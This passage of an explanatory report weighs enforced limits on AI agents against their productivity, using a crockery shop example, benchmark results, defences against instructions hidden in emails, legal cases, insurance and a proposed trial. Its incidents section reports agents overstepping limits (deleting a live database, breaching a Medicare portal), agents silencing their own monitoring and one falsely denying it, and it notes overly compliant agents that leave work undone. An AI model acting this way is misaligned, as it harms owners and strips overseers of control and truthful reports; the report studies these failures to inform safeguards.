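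Banerjee and colleagues state that their results, including the gap of about 15 points, do not establish a causal trade-off between safety and usefulness. The two groups contain different tasks, and nobody ran the same task with and without its prohibition. The benchmark includes customers who try to manipulate the agent and requests that it should refuse, and these tasks may be harder whatever the rules are. The mix of business areas may also differ between the groups, which could affect the gap because average success ranged from 56% in customer support to 90% in onboarding.

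The benchmark also doesn't test enforcement, because it mainly grades whether an agent respected a prohibition. An attempt at a forbidden action counts against the agent even when the tool rejects it. An agent that tried something forbidden, read the error message and then completed the task properly would fail this benchmark but could succeed in Hong and colleagues' study.

Broken prohibitions can't explain the whole gap. Agents broke at least one prohibition in 232 trials. If they had met every requirement in those trials, success on the 165 tasks would have risen from 66.8% to 75.6%, still below 82.1%. In another 644 trials, they respected the prohibitions but got something else wrong. Across the whole benchmark, every system failed most often by not carrying out the required actions correctly.

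A high compliance rate can be a bad sign. Banerjee and colleagues point out that an agent can avoid a forbidden action by deciding against it, by doing nothing, or because it was never offered the tool for it. The most compliant system, Nemotron Super 3 120B, respected the prohibitions in 95.2% of trials but completed only 59.4% of the same tasks. It ranked fourteenth of sixteen overall and made the fewest tool calls per task. A shop owner who chose an agent only by how rarely it broke rules might get one that leaves much of her work unfinished.

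### Protections that lower completion

Some protections reduce the work that agents finish. CaMeL, a defence against instructions hidden in emails and documents, splits an agent's work between two models. One model receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. The other reads the emails and documents but has no access to tools, so instructions hidden in them cannot add a step to the plan.

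Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured how much this reduces success on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, such as finding which of a chiller's sensors could reveal an overheating compressor. Several agents worked together on each task. With CaMeL protecting each agent, the success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it fell by an average of 13.4 points. A stricter version, which also controls what agents pass to one another, lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest.

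Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. When a search result shows that the task needs another step, an ordinary agent can take it, but an agent using CaMeL can follow only the paths already in its program. In other cases, one agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the plan continued with that data.

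These losses came from taking away the agent's freedom to change its plan in response to what it learned. The experiment had no rules about which actions were allowed, so prohibitions did not cause them. The losses are good evidence for Korinek and Balwit's point that an agent needs discretion to use what it knows. The strongest models lost less, which suggests that better planning can replace some of that discretion, though 13.4 points is still a large loss.

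*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) largely avoids the problem by letting the limits change during the task. As in other task-by-task schemes, a model writes the access rules from the user's request, and the rules cover the details of each tool call. For example, a user might ask the agent to carry out a to-do list that a colleague has emailed. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent Slack messages, so the model proposes wider access. Software automatically applies any change that narrows the agent's access, but a change that widens it needs approval.

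In tests with GPT-4o on banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, agents with these rules finished about as many tasks as agents without them. Agents finished fewer tasks with a cruder filter, which chose some tools at the start and removed the rest. They also finished fewer when Shi and colleagues kept the initial rules fixed than when the researchers allowed them to change.

The main results come from a setting that approved every request for wider access. A real owner would have to read those requests or accept the risk of approving them all. Only 6% of the changes needed approval, which is a small burden for someone at her desk. But a request that arrives at midnight has to wait until morning, like the $80 claim.

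Fixing limits in advance need not cause this loss if the agent can still choose its own steps. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, uses the small core of an operating system to control which tools each agent can reach, and nobody can change those permissions while the system runs. In an example accounts team, one agent reads suppliers' emails but cannot pay anyone, a second approves payments, and a third makes them. Each agent still decides what to do next with the tools it has. On a standard benchmark, Alhindi found no significant reduction in completed tasks.

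This differs from CaMeL, which fixes the steps as well as the tools. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. Alhindi's design also assumes the builder knows the team's job in advance. If the builder guesses wrong, the agents will lack something they need, as happened in a fifth of the tasks in Noyan's experiment with predicted permissions.

### Hindered work and forbidden work

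An owner can lose work to a rule in two ways. The rule can hinder work that it permits, as when an agent meets a refusal and abandons a refund it could have issued correctly. It can also forbid work that may be worth having. The benchmarks can detect only the first kind of loss, because their designers treated the rules as correct. In the airline tasks, for example, some customers ask for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counts refusing as the right answer.

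The scoring criteria for the medical tasks predate the rules that Hong and colleagues enforced, so the scores don't measure whether agents obeyed those rules. But none of the 300 tasks was written to conflict with a rule, and the researchers gave the simulated users the information needed to satisfy the patient-authorization rule. The test therefore shows whether the checks interfered with ordinary medical-records work, but not what a hospital would lose by forbidding some of that work.

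The invented firm with 1,000 tasks a month shows how far a benchmark score can differ from the amount of work done. Suppose its ban covers 100 tasks that customers legitimately want, and the agent completes 80% of the other 900. The agent ignores the ban half the time when the ban is only a written instruction, and never when software enforces it.

| | Written instruction only | Enforced ban |
|---|---|---|
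| Permitted tasks completed | 720 | 720 |
| Forbidden tasks completed | 50 | 0 |
| Forbidden tasks refused | 50 | 100 |
| Benchmark score | 77% | 82% |
| Tasks the firm gets done | 770 | 720 |

A benchmark that counts each correct refusal as a success gives the enforced ban 820 points out of 1,000 and the written instruction 770. Enforcement therefore raises the score by five percentage points, even though the firm gets 50 fewer tasks done. The score leaves out both the $10 the firm saves on each task and the $200,000 it could lose. The 50 tasks would save the firm $500, but as before, they are worth doing only if the chance of the loss is below 1 in 20,000 per task.

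Something similar may have contributed to the car assistant's improvement. That benchmark has a separate grade for following the rules, which rose from 0.83 to 0.97 with enforcement. If some runs had failed only because the assistant broke a rule, enforcement would raise the success rate without making the assistant more useful to a driver who wanted the forbidden action.

The results still matter, because many rules forbid things that the owner never wants, such as cancelling another customer's ticket. For those rules, hindered work is the only work at stake, so the benchmarks measure the right thing. They are much less informative about the shop owner's $50 cap, which forbids refunds that the shop owes. A benchmark that treats waiting for her as the correct response to an $80 claim will count the customer's night of waiting as a success.

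In *Safe and Policy-Compliant Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI*, Pasupuleti, Allala and colleagues (2026) simulate groups of agents that approve payments, adjust payroll and release software. They compare each method with the best result available to agents that ignore the rules, so work that a rule forbids counts as a loss. Fixed rules that only rejected bad proposals kept 66% to 75% of that best result's value, and 8% to 19% of runs ended in deadlock.

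The researchers' own method replaces a forbidden proposal with the nearest permitted one and lets the agents try again if the combined result is still unacceptable. It kept between 92% and 97% of the value without breaking any rule, so at most 3% to 8% of the value in these simulations depended on doing something forbidden. Fixed rules lost roughly another 20 to 26 percentage points of value on work the rules allowed, depending on the scenario. The values come from formulas the researchers chose, so a real firm's proportions could be very different.

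## Whether a stated limit holds and who can rely on it

The shop owner can stop checking each refund only if her limits on the agent hold. Even without an attack, a limit can fail if it exists only as words in the agent's instructions, covers each action but not their total, or depends on a term that no program can check.

### Limits that exist only in the instructions

In Hong and colleagues' tests, agents broke a checkable rule in at least a fifth of runs when the rules appeared only in their instructions. This result fits the advice that Spain's data-protection regulator, the AEPD, gives individual users in its guide *Asistentes y agentes de IA*. The AEPD encourages people to tell an agent whom it may write to, how much it may spend and when it must stop and ask, but adds that such limits guide the agent and do not replace permissions and confirmations.

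Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, went further in an October 2026 essay discussed in *The Insider Problem* (Brown, 2026). He argued that the controls on a model have to sit outside it, where the model can't bypass or tamper with them. Microsoft sells such controls, as Brown points out. For any permission, Brown, a technology consultant, would ask whether it expires, whether the model can edit the boundary, and whether a named person can shut the agent off. Asking whether the model can edit the boundary isn't quite enough, because a model can ignore a written rule that it can't edit. VeloXP's stored bans may have this weakness.

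### A cap on each refund but not on the total

The shop's daily cap also protects against customers who exploit the $50 limit. The Next Web's *Why businesses need clearer limits before AI agents are authorized to act* gives a hypothetical example from Madhuri Chandoor, founder of the security company PromptHalo. A user asks for ten $50 refunds instead of one $500 refund that a person would have to review, and all ten pass.

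If a customer kept making false claims for $50 refunds on the same order, a $300 daily cap would stop the shop's payment software after six refunds. The customer would still have the $300, and nobody else could get a refund until the next day. A cap on each order works better. The software adds up everything it has refunded on an order and refuses to go above the price the customer paid. Someone could still spread false claims over several orders, so the owner also needs the daily cap.

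Chandoor recommends building a profile of the agent's normal behaviour and flagging unusual sequences, as banks do to detect fraud. This could catch patterns that nobody thought to forbid, but the owner can't use it to work out the most she could lose.

She can't quite work out her worst case from a daily cap either. If the cap resets at midnight, a faulty agent can pay out $300 just before and $300 just after. A cap on any 24-hour period prevents that, but the fault may last longer than a day, so the worst case also depends on how soon somebody looks. If the fault costs the full $300 every day and the owner reads the refunds only on Fridays, she can lose $2,100 before she notices. Larger firms may take much longer. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) cites a public register of 59 AI-agent incidents since July 2025, kept by the security firm Manifold.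 The median incident took 70 days to come to light, and security controls detected only 11 of the 59. A fault that ran for 70 days under a $300 daily cap could cost $21,000.

A combined limit on several agents is hard to enforce when nobody has a complete list of them. The Next Web also reports a 2026 IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, in which 70% said that teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track it.

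### Rules that no program can check

Software can't enforce a rule against sharing "private" information until somebody defines "private". Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks that test the security or safety of agents and found that 85% contain no rule precise enough to verify. Forty-nine give the agent no rules and rely on its common sense. Another 19 give only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", with no definition of the term. Seven have verifiable rules, and the researchers could not classify the other five.

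Vague terms can lead even a benchmark's designers to contradict themselves. In one benchmark for customer-management software, two tasks contain almost the same question about whether a sales lead is qualified. The agent is supposed to refuse one as a breach of privacy and answer the other. Hong and colleagues had planned to write precise rules for benchmarks like this one but gave up because such conflicts were common. The 85% figure applies to what researchers test, and firms may write clearer rules for their own agents.

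The researchers then examined 126 rules for agents in customer service, cars and medical records, and judged that code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%.

| Agent | Rules examined | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| Car assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |

Most of the 93 need only a simple check. Five, all medical, require software that tracks the order of the agent's actions or where information goes.

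The sample is skewed towards rules that code can check. Hong and colleagues chose the customer-service and car benchmarks because their rules were already verifiable, and they had language models write the medical rules, asking for verifiable ones. A shop owner's list would probably contain more rules like "be generous with regulars". But the researchers regard 74% as a lower bound because they considered only six types of check.

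The rules that code could not enforce were of four kinds:

- rules about tone and manner, such as staying neutral
- rules against making up information
- rules that require a set procedure, such as asking for a customer's details before the details of a trip
- rules that need common sense, such as not offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it

An owner can sometimes replace such a rule with a cruder one that code can check. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking compensation until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation", but then a customer who writes "I'd like compensation, please" gets nothing. The crockery shop would do better to let the agent judge what counts as a request and have software cap what it can pay.

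Hong and colleagues also prefer rules that cover all of an agent's work over rules written for each task. If a model writes the rules for each task, the owner has to trust the model again, and few users will write precise rules for every request themselves. This is a fair objection, though it hardly applies when the request is already as exact as "Send Bob $100".

### What the rules leave out

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't settle what should happen in every situation. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart built a theory of ownership on this idea in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). When two parties can't list every use of an asset in advance, one of them needs the right to decide the cases the contract leaves out. Grossman and Hart call such rights "residual rights of control" and define ownership as holding them.

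Their theory is about firms and the assets they own, but somebody also has to decide the cases that an agent's rules don't cover. If the shop owner grants broad access and lists some bans, the agent decides everything the list omits. If she instead lists what the agent may do, as Saltzer and Schroeder advise, she decides the omitted cases herself, but the customer has to wait until she is awake.

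Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield apply the idea to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). They say the goal designers give an AI system is like an incomplete contract. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because law and social norms supply the missing terms. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems need some way to fill these gaps as people do.

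An agent that could do this would handle the rule about compensation much better than a program that looks for one word. But the owner couldn't know beforehand how it would fill each gap, so she couldn't work out from its good sense the most she could lose.

### Limits in recent incidents

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which bars all changes to the program, and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission, but the agent still had access to the live database. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones, which would replace part of the written rule with an enforced limit.

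Enforcement can fail too. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It bypassed the portal's access controls, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it reached both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in September and said the government did not believe at that stage that the agent had obtained personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI had told the agent to keep out of such systems. The controls that failed belonged to the Australian government, which had not chosen to use the agent.

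ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases, disclosed by OpenAI in October 2026, in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitor them. One agent had earlier been told not to send messages during a search, and it took this as a reason to silence automatic alerts to the security team. Another removed a monitoring connection while moving a program, then falsely told the user that it had not. Both had considered whether to preserve the safeguards. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield hope AI systems will learn to fill gaps in their instructions, but these agents did so badly. The silenced alerts also show how a prohibition can do damage when an agent applies it too widely.

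Smaller incidents can happen even when the user sets no explicit limit. Vogel describes an investor who asked an AI assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. He presumably thought "find" was clear enough, but the assistant booked a table, and he faced a $200 cancellation fee.

| Incident | The limit | Stated to the agent | Enforced by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database | No changes during the freeze | Yes, repeatedly | No |
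| Medicare portal | No access to non-public files | Unclear | Yes, by the portal, but it failed |
| Silenced security alerts | Keep the monitoring working | Apparently not | No |
| Removed monitoring connection | Keep the monitoring working | Apparently not | No |
| Dinner reservation | Search without booking | Only by implication | No |

None of these agents clearly had a limit that was both stated and enforced. An owner can't infer from these cases how often such limits fail, because a limit that works rarely makes the news. Developers' disclosures may eventually help. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026 with six reports, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour. But disclosure is voluntary, so a company that reports more incidents than its competitors may just be more open about them.

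### Promises that bind the owner

A limit can also work as the owner intended and still not protect her, because the customer didn't know about it. In common-law countries, people who act for someone else have actual authority to do what that person has allowed. They may also have apparent authority, if that person's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that they have permission. A private instruction reduces actual authority but not apparent authority, so a business may have to honour a deal that it forbade its employee to make.

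In the English case *Watteau v Fenwick* (1893), the owners of a beerhouse had forbidden its manager to buy cigars for the business. He bought some on credit anyway, and the court made the owners pay the seller. Lawyers still dispute the reasoning, because the seller thought the manager owned the beerhouse and so could not have relied on anything the owners had done.

The crockery shop's owner has put an agent in charge of her refunds inbox. A customer could reasonably believe that the agent may promise an $80 refund for an $80 item, even if the owner has privately set a lower cap. That belief wouldn't be reasonable for a $5,000 refund on a teapot. A customer who got a promise by falsely claiming that the owner had approved it couldn't rely on it either.

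Courts may have to reach the same outcome on different grounds, because the law doesn't usually treat software as a legal agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Vogel, a former US associate deputy attorney general who runs the AI-governance organisation EqualAI, notes that a company sued in California can no longer defend itself by saying its AI acted on its own. But she also writes that people have not yet settled what authorization means when software acts.

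*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known case about a promise from an AI system. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But Air Canada didn't accept applications after the journey, and the chatbot's reply linked to a page that stated this. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that somebody relies on, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.

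The decision doesn't rest on apparent authority, and it doesn't bind other courts. The chatbot had no power to pay anyone, so the case is a warning about payment caps. The shop's software can block a $400 refund, but it can't stop the agent from telling a customer that $400 is on its way. Hong and colleagues found four kinds of rule that code could not enforce, and one of them is a rule against giving customers false information.

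Code can still help a little. One of the checks in their study is a response template, a fixed message that software sends in place of one the agent writes. The shop's payment software could use a template to tell each customer how much it has refunded. The owner could also add a line to every email from the agent saying that an offer isn't final until the customer receives the software's confirmation. After *Moffatt*, she shouldn't count on a correct statement elsewhere on her website to protect her. She doesn't need to publish the $50 cap, and doing so might attract many claims just under that amount.

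The Spanish guide also covers other people's interests. The AEPD warns users that they may be responsible for what they have allowed an agent to do. It also says that people who hear from an agent should not be confused about who is acting, and that a user's consent doesn't cover the personal data of everyone else in the mailbox. *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026), which dates the guide to 27 October 2026, applies this to workplaces, where the organisation, not the employee, is responsible for such data. The shop's customers therefore also depend on limits on what the agent may read and where it may send that information.

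### Why banks apply their own limits

A bank has even less reason to rely on a limit set privately between a customer and her agent. The customer may have told the agent never to move more than $100, but if it logs in with her password, the bank sees only a valid login with full access to the account.

On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that the bank would not admit "just any outside agent". Fortune's Hong (2026), in *"You don't want rogue agents"*, reports that JPMorgan blocks agents that try to log in to accounts with customers' credentials, but supports data sharing that customers authorise through open-banking providers. Brown, citing CNBC, says an agent can use such a provider to read a balance but not to send money or pay a bill. JPMorgan doesn't have to know what the customer told the agent, because its own limit applies to every outside agent.

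*华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社), describes similar limits at other institutions. Citi does not let third-party agents log in to customers' accounts. Bank of America's chief executive wants a person to help authorise money going out. The broker Charles Schwab blocks unauthorised agents but plans a controlled connection through which they could see balances and research without making transfers. Its chief executive said the worry was outside agents running inside Schwab's systems beyond its control, not AI itself. The German bank Scalable Capital allows more. Since August 2026, its customers have been able to place trades through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, but they must approve the trades, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money.

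The banks also have commercial reasons to keep outside agents away from customers' money. JPMorgan is testing its own agent, and Schwab is promoting its own assistant. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned in September that AI assistants could automatically move savings from accounts that pay about 0.1% to accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%, which would benefit customers but cost banks money. Wells Fargo's chief executive called the worry completely exaggerated. According to Vogel, White House adviser David Sacks has defended the agents by arguing that customers share their data willingly.

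Dimon also said that customers who authorise an outside agent must take responsibility for that decision. This would be easier to accept if customers could give the bank their own limits. Meta and the customer-service company Sierra are developing a standard called Poppy for how a personal agent identifies itself and gets the customer's permission. If such a standard also carried the $100 limit in a form the bank could verify, the bank could enforce that limit instead of refusing every payment. Sharma and colleagues' system, which ties each payment to the user's request, is one way to do this.

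### What insurers will pay for

Insurance may not cover harm that an owner's limits fail to prevent. Until recently, ordinary business policies often covered such harm by default, because they didn't mention AI. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that this began to change in January 2026, when the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One form removes general-liability cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines broadly enough to include any trained model that can produce text. The crockery shop's agent would therefore count. If the agent told a customer that a cracked teapot was safe and the teapot then scalded someone, a policy with this exclusion might not pay.

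Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are also spreading through policies that cover professional mistakes, and that most clients haven't checked their cover. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

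Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policy wording instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). The insurer QBE, for example, still covers losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Coverage is harder to determine when an agent causes a loss through access that the firm deliberately gave it. Most cyber policies are written for a specific security event, and in these cases there may be no intruder or stolen password. If an agent worked as designed but made a costly decision, some insurers may classify that as a non-cyber event.

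Lyons and Claims Journal both report that insurers have little loss history to use in pricing these risks. Insurers also worry that one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. An enforced cap on the total would at least give them a maximum loss to work from, if they could verify the cap.

The shop's most likely loss is a series of mistaken refunds that its agent had permission to pay. General-liability policies cover harm to other people, not money the shop has overpaid, and a cyber insurer might decide there was no security event. The owner would then bear the whole loss, limited only by her own caps and how soon she noticed.

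## What would show that restricted agents stay productive

An owner who pays for her agent's mistakes needs to know whether her limits leave her better off, and the number of refunds the agent completes won't tell her. A better measure starts with the value of the work she accepts and subtracts what that work costs her:

net value = accepted work − supervision − rework − upkeep of the limits − losses

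Work counts as accepted if the person who delegated it keeps it and nobody has to undo it later. In their survey *Work Agents*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) likewise count the effort people spend describing, checking and revising an agent's work, along with repairs and maintenance.

Suppose the invented firm, with its 1,000 tasks a month at $10 each and its $6 checks, could run its agent in either of two ways:

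| | No added limits, every task checked | Known limits, one task in five checked |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 860 | 780 |
| Tasks accepted | 800 | 740 |
| Value of accepted work | $8,000 | $7,400 |
| Supervision | $6,000 | $1,200 |
| Rework | $300 | $200 |
| Upkeep of the limits | $0 | $600 |
| Losses | $200 | $200 |
| Net value | $1,500 | $5,200 |

The agent completes 80 fewer tasks under the limits, but the firm keeps $3,700 more because it skips 800 checks. If the owner still checked every task, she would keep only $400 under the limits. A trial therefore has to measure how much owners check as well as what agents do.

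### Measures that mislead

Two agents with nearly the same completion rate can need very different amounts of supervision. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach a target of 76% correct, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. At $6 a review, the extra reviews would cost the invented firm $576 a month.

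The number of actions can also be misleading, because an agent may take more of them when it is struggling. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini and many Claude models took more actions on hard tasks.

The number of code changes agents produce doesn't measure the value of those changes or the supervision they required. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from the payments company Stripe that it merges more than 1,300 agent-written changes each week, after human review. The figure doesn't show how long the reviews took or what the changes were worth. The size of a change is also a poor measure of productivity. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) compared ordinary requests with requests that spelled out an agent's limits and what it had to report.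 The more detailed requests led to code changes that were 45% larger, mostly because of extra tests, but the agents' work was correct with both kinds of request.

Owners' estimates of the time they save are also unreliable. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes a trial in which 16 experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them 20% to 24% faster, but took 19% longer with them. The tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown may no longer apply, but the programmers' mistaken estimate is a good reason to time people's work instead of asking them how much time they saved.

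### A trial with four conditions

To separate the effect of limiting an agent from the effect of knowing about the limits, researchers could randomly assign firms or teams to four conditions:

- no added limits
- disclosed limits, which software enforces and the researchers explain to the owner
- undisclosed limits, which are the same but which nobody describes to the owner
- approval prompts instead of the limits

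| Comparison | What it isolates | Koby's view predicts | Critics of limits predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed limits and no added limits | Restricting the agent | Smaller losses, about as much checking | Less accepted work |
| Disclosed and undisclosed limits | The owner's knowledge | Less checking, more work handed over | Little difference |
| Disclosed limits and no added limits | Both effects together | Higher net value | Lower net value |
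| Disclosed limits and approval prompts | Deciding in advance instead of case by case | Less supervision for similar losses | Less waiting, but more good actions blocked |

Supporters of task-by-task permissions would expect fixed limits to block a lot of legitimate work, whether or not owners know about the limits. To test task-by-task permissions, researchers could give them to half the teams in the disclosed condition, under the same ceiling.

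Agents need the same instructions and error messages in both conditions with limits. Otherwise, the comparison would confuse the effect of what the owner knows with the effect of what the agent knows. Some owners will work out an undisclosed limit from the requests it blocks, so the researchers should ask all owners at the end what they thought their agent could not do.

Researchers should randomise whole teams rather than individual tasks, because an owner who knows about a limit on one task will still know about it on the next. Teams also differ in how much they trust agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that the autonomy developers gave their agents varied much more between developers than between types of work. Measuring how much each team delegates and checks before the trial would help correct for these differences.

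Prompting for approval before every action would represent approval unfairly if most actions were harmless. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for how many actions to review. Let *c* be the cost of a review, *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and *β* the rate at which errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The best share to leave unreviewed is (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*), if that lies between 0 and 1. In an example where *h* is a third of *c*, the share is 78%. When *h* is greater than *c*, every action needs a review. This applies to the invented firm at the original odds of disaster, where the expected loss is $20 a task and a review costs $6.

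### Consent and safety

The undisclosed condition withholds information from people who depend on the agent. Before anyone joins, researchers should tell them that their agent may have limits they won't hear about until the end, and should never tell anyone that their agent has no limits. An owner in this condition is safer than one whose agent has no limits, but her urgent work may not get done because the agent refuses and she can't tell why. Someone on the research team should be able to lift a block immediately, and should record each time they do.

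The teams with no added limits face more danger. All four conditions need the same safeguards, such as separate backups and a cap on total payments, so that the experiment can't ruin anyone's business. The researchers must also decide in advance who pays for losses. Customers haven't agreed to any of this, so an ethics board should also consider how an agent could harm them.

In a fifth condition, researchers could falsely tell owners that their agents were limited. This would show the effect of belief alone, but it would encourage owners to stop checking agents that could hurt them.

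### What to record

Researchers should list all the suitable jobs that reach each team, including those that people keep for themselves. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) made some small changes by hand because explaining them to an agent would have taken longer. The completion rate also depends on which jobs people delegate. Suppose a team whose agent has no limits delegates 100 easy jobs, and the agent finishes 90. A team whose agent has known limits delegates the same 100 jobs and 60 harder ones, and its agent finishes 90 of the easy jobs and 36 of the harder ones. The second team has a lower completion rate, 79% rather than 90%, but its agent finishes 126 jobs instead of 90.

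Owners who check less will notice fewer mistakes, which would make the disclosed limits look better than they are. To prevent this, reviewers who don't know which condition a team is in should audit a random sample of every team's work.

Surapani and colleagues list nine things that tests of access controls should measure, including delay and false denials. They write that studies "almost always" omit false denials, so a system that refuses everything can get a perfect score for blocking attacks. They want researchers to report security and usefulness on the same tasks. Their list leaves out the burden on users, but elsewhere they say the right number of approval prompts is an unresolved problem. Delay matters much more for some limits than for others. If a software check takes a tenth of a second, 200 checks add 20 seconds to a job, while an approval prompt sent at midnight might add eight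 hours.

Rabanser and colleagues also want tests to measure consistency, and they measure it by running each task several times. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of the runs, it scores (2*p* − 1)² on that task, and its overall score is the average over all tasks. An agent that handles every kind of refund correctly 80% of the time scores 0.36. An agent that always handles four kinds correctly and always fails at the fifth scores 1. Both complete 80% of refunds, but the second agent's owner can delegate four kinds and handle the fifth herself. The researchers found low consistency in all 15 models they tested.

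They measure the severity of harm separately and leave safety out of their overall score, because a rare disaster may barely change an average. Their severity weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest. An owner should record losses in dollars, since a $200,000 loss is more than 16,000 times as large as an unwarranted $12 refund.

The approval condition could follow Hsu and colleagues' advice to record how long people take over each request and how often they edit or reject one. They also suggest planting incorrect requests and blocking them before they do any harm. An owner who approves a planted $400 refund for a $38 teapot is probably no longer reading the requests.

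### The closest experiments so far

No published field experiment appears to have randomly varied what agents are allowed to do, though companies may have run such tests privately. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which covered 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024. Alibaba randomly chose some workers to supervise an agent that handled standard requests, while the others answered every chat themselves.

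Chats became shorter on average, but customers gave much lower ratings to the kind of chat the agent handled. Workers with an agent also paid more attention to their other chats, a benefit that a study of only the agent's chats would have missed. The experiment shows why a trial should measure all of a team's work. However, it compared workers with and without an agent, rather than agents with different permissions.

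Yan (2026) did vary permissions in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, but in a simulation. The 113 participants supervised an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another saw only those a model flagged, and a third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

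The people who wrote rules blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who had to approve each action themselves. The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They did not reliably save time when the time spent writing the rules was included.

This is weak evidence against Koby because a rule that requires asking isn't a prohibition, nobody had real money at stake, and assignment to the groups was only partly random. But it suggests that if owners in the four-condition trial wrote their own limits, many would recreate the approval condition, so the researchers should choose the limits.

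### How many tasks a trial needs

Suppose the agent completes a share *p*₁ of tasks without limits and *p*₂ with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each condition needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent tasks. Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% takes about 2,940 tasks per condition, or 11,760 for all four. With 50 tasks per condition, as in a small benchmark, a trial could reliably detect only a fall from 80% to about 55%.

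Tasks from the same team aren't independent, because one owner's habits affect them all. If each team contributes *m* tasks and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the researchers must multiply the number of tasks by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 100 tasks per team and a correlation of 0.05, each condition needs about 17,500 tasks from 175 teams. Even with 1,000 tasks per team, each condition would still need 150 teams, so recruiting more teams is far more useful than running the trial for longer.

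A trial that finds no significant fall in completion may have missed a real one. The researchers have to decide beforehand how large a fall an owner would tolerate, then rule out anything larger. Yan set no such margin and so doesn't claim that the three permission designs completed the required work equally well. If the true completion rate is 80% with and without limits, ruling out a fall of three percentage points takes about 2,790 independent tasks per condition, again with 80% power. For the invented firm, a fall of that size means 30 fewer completed tasks a month, or $300, which the owner could recover by skipping 50 checks.

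### What zero incidents can show

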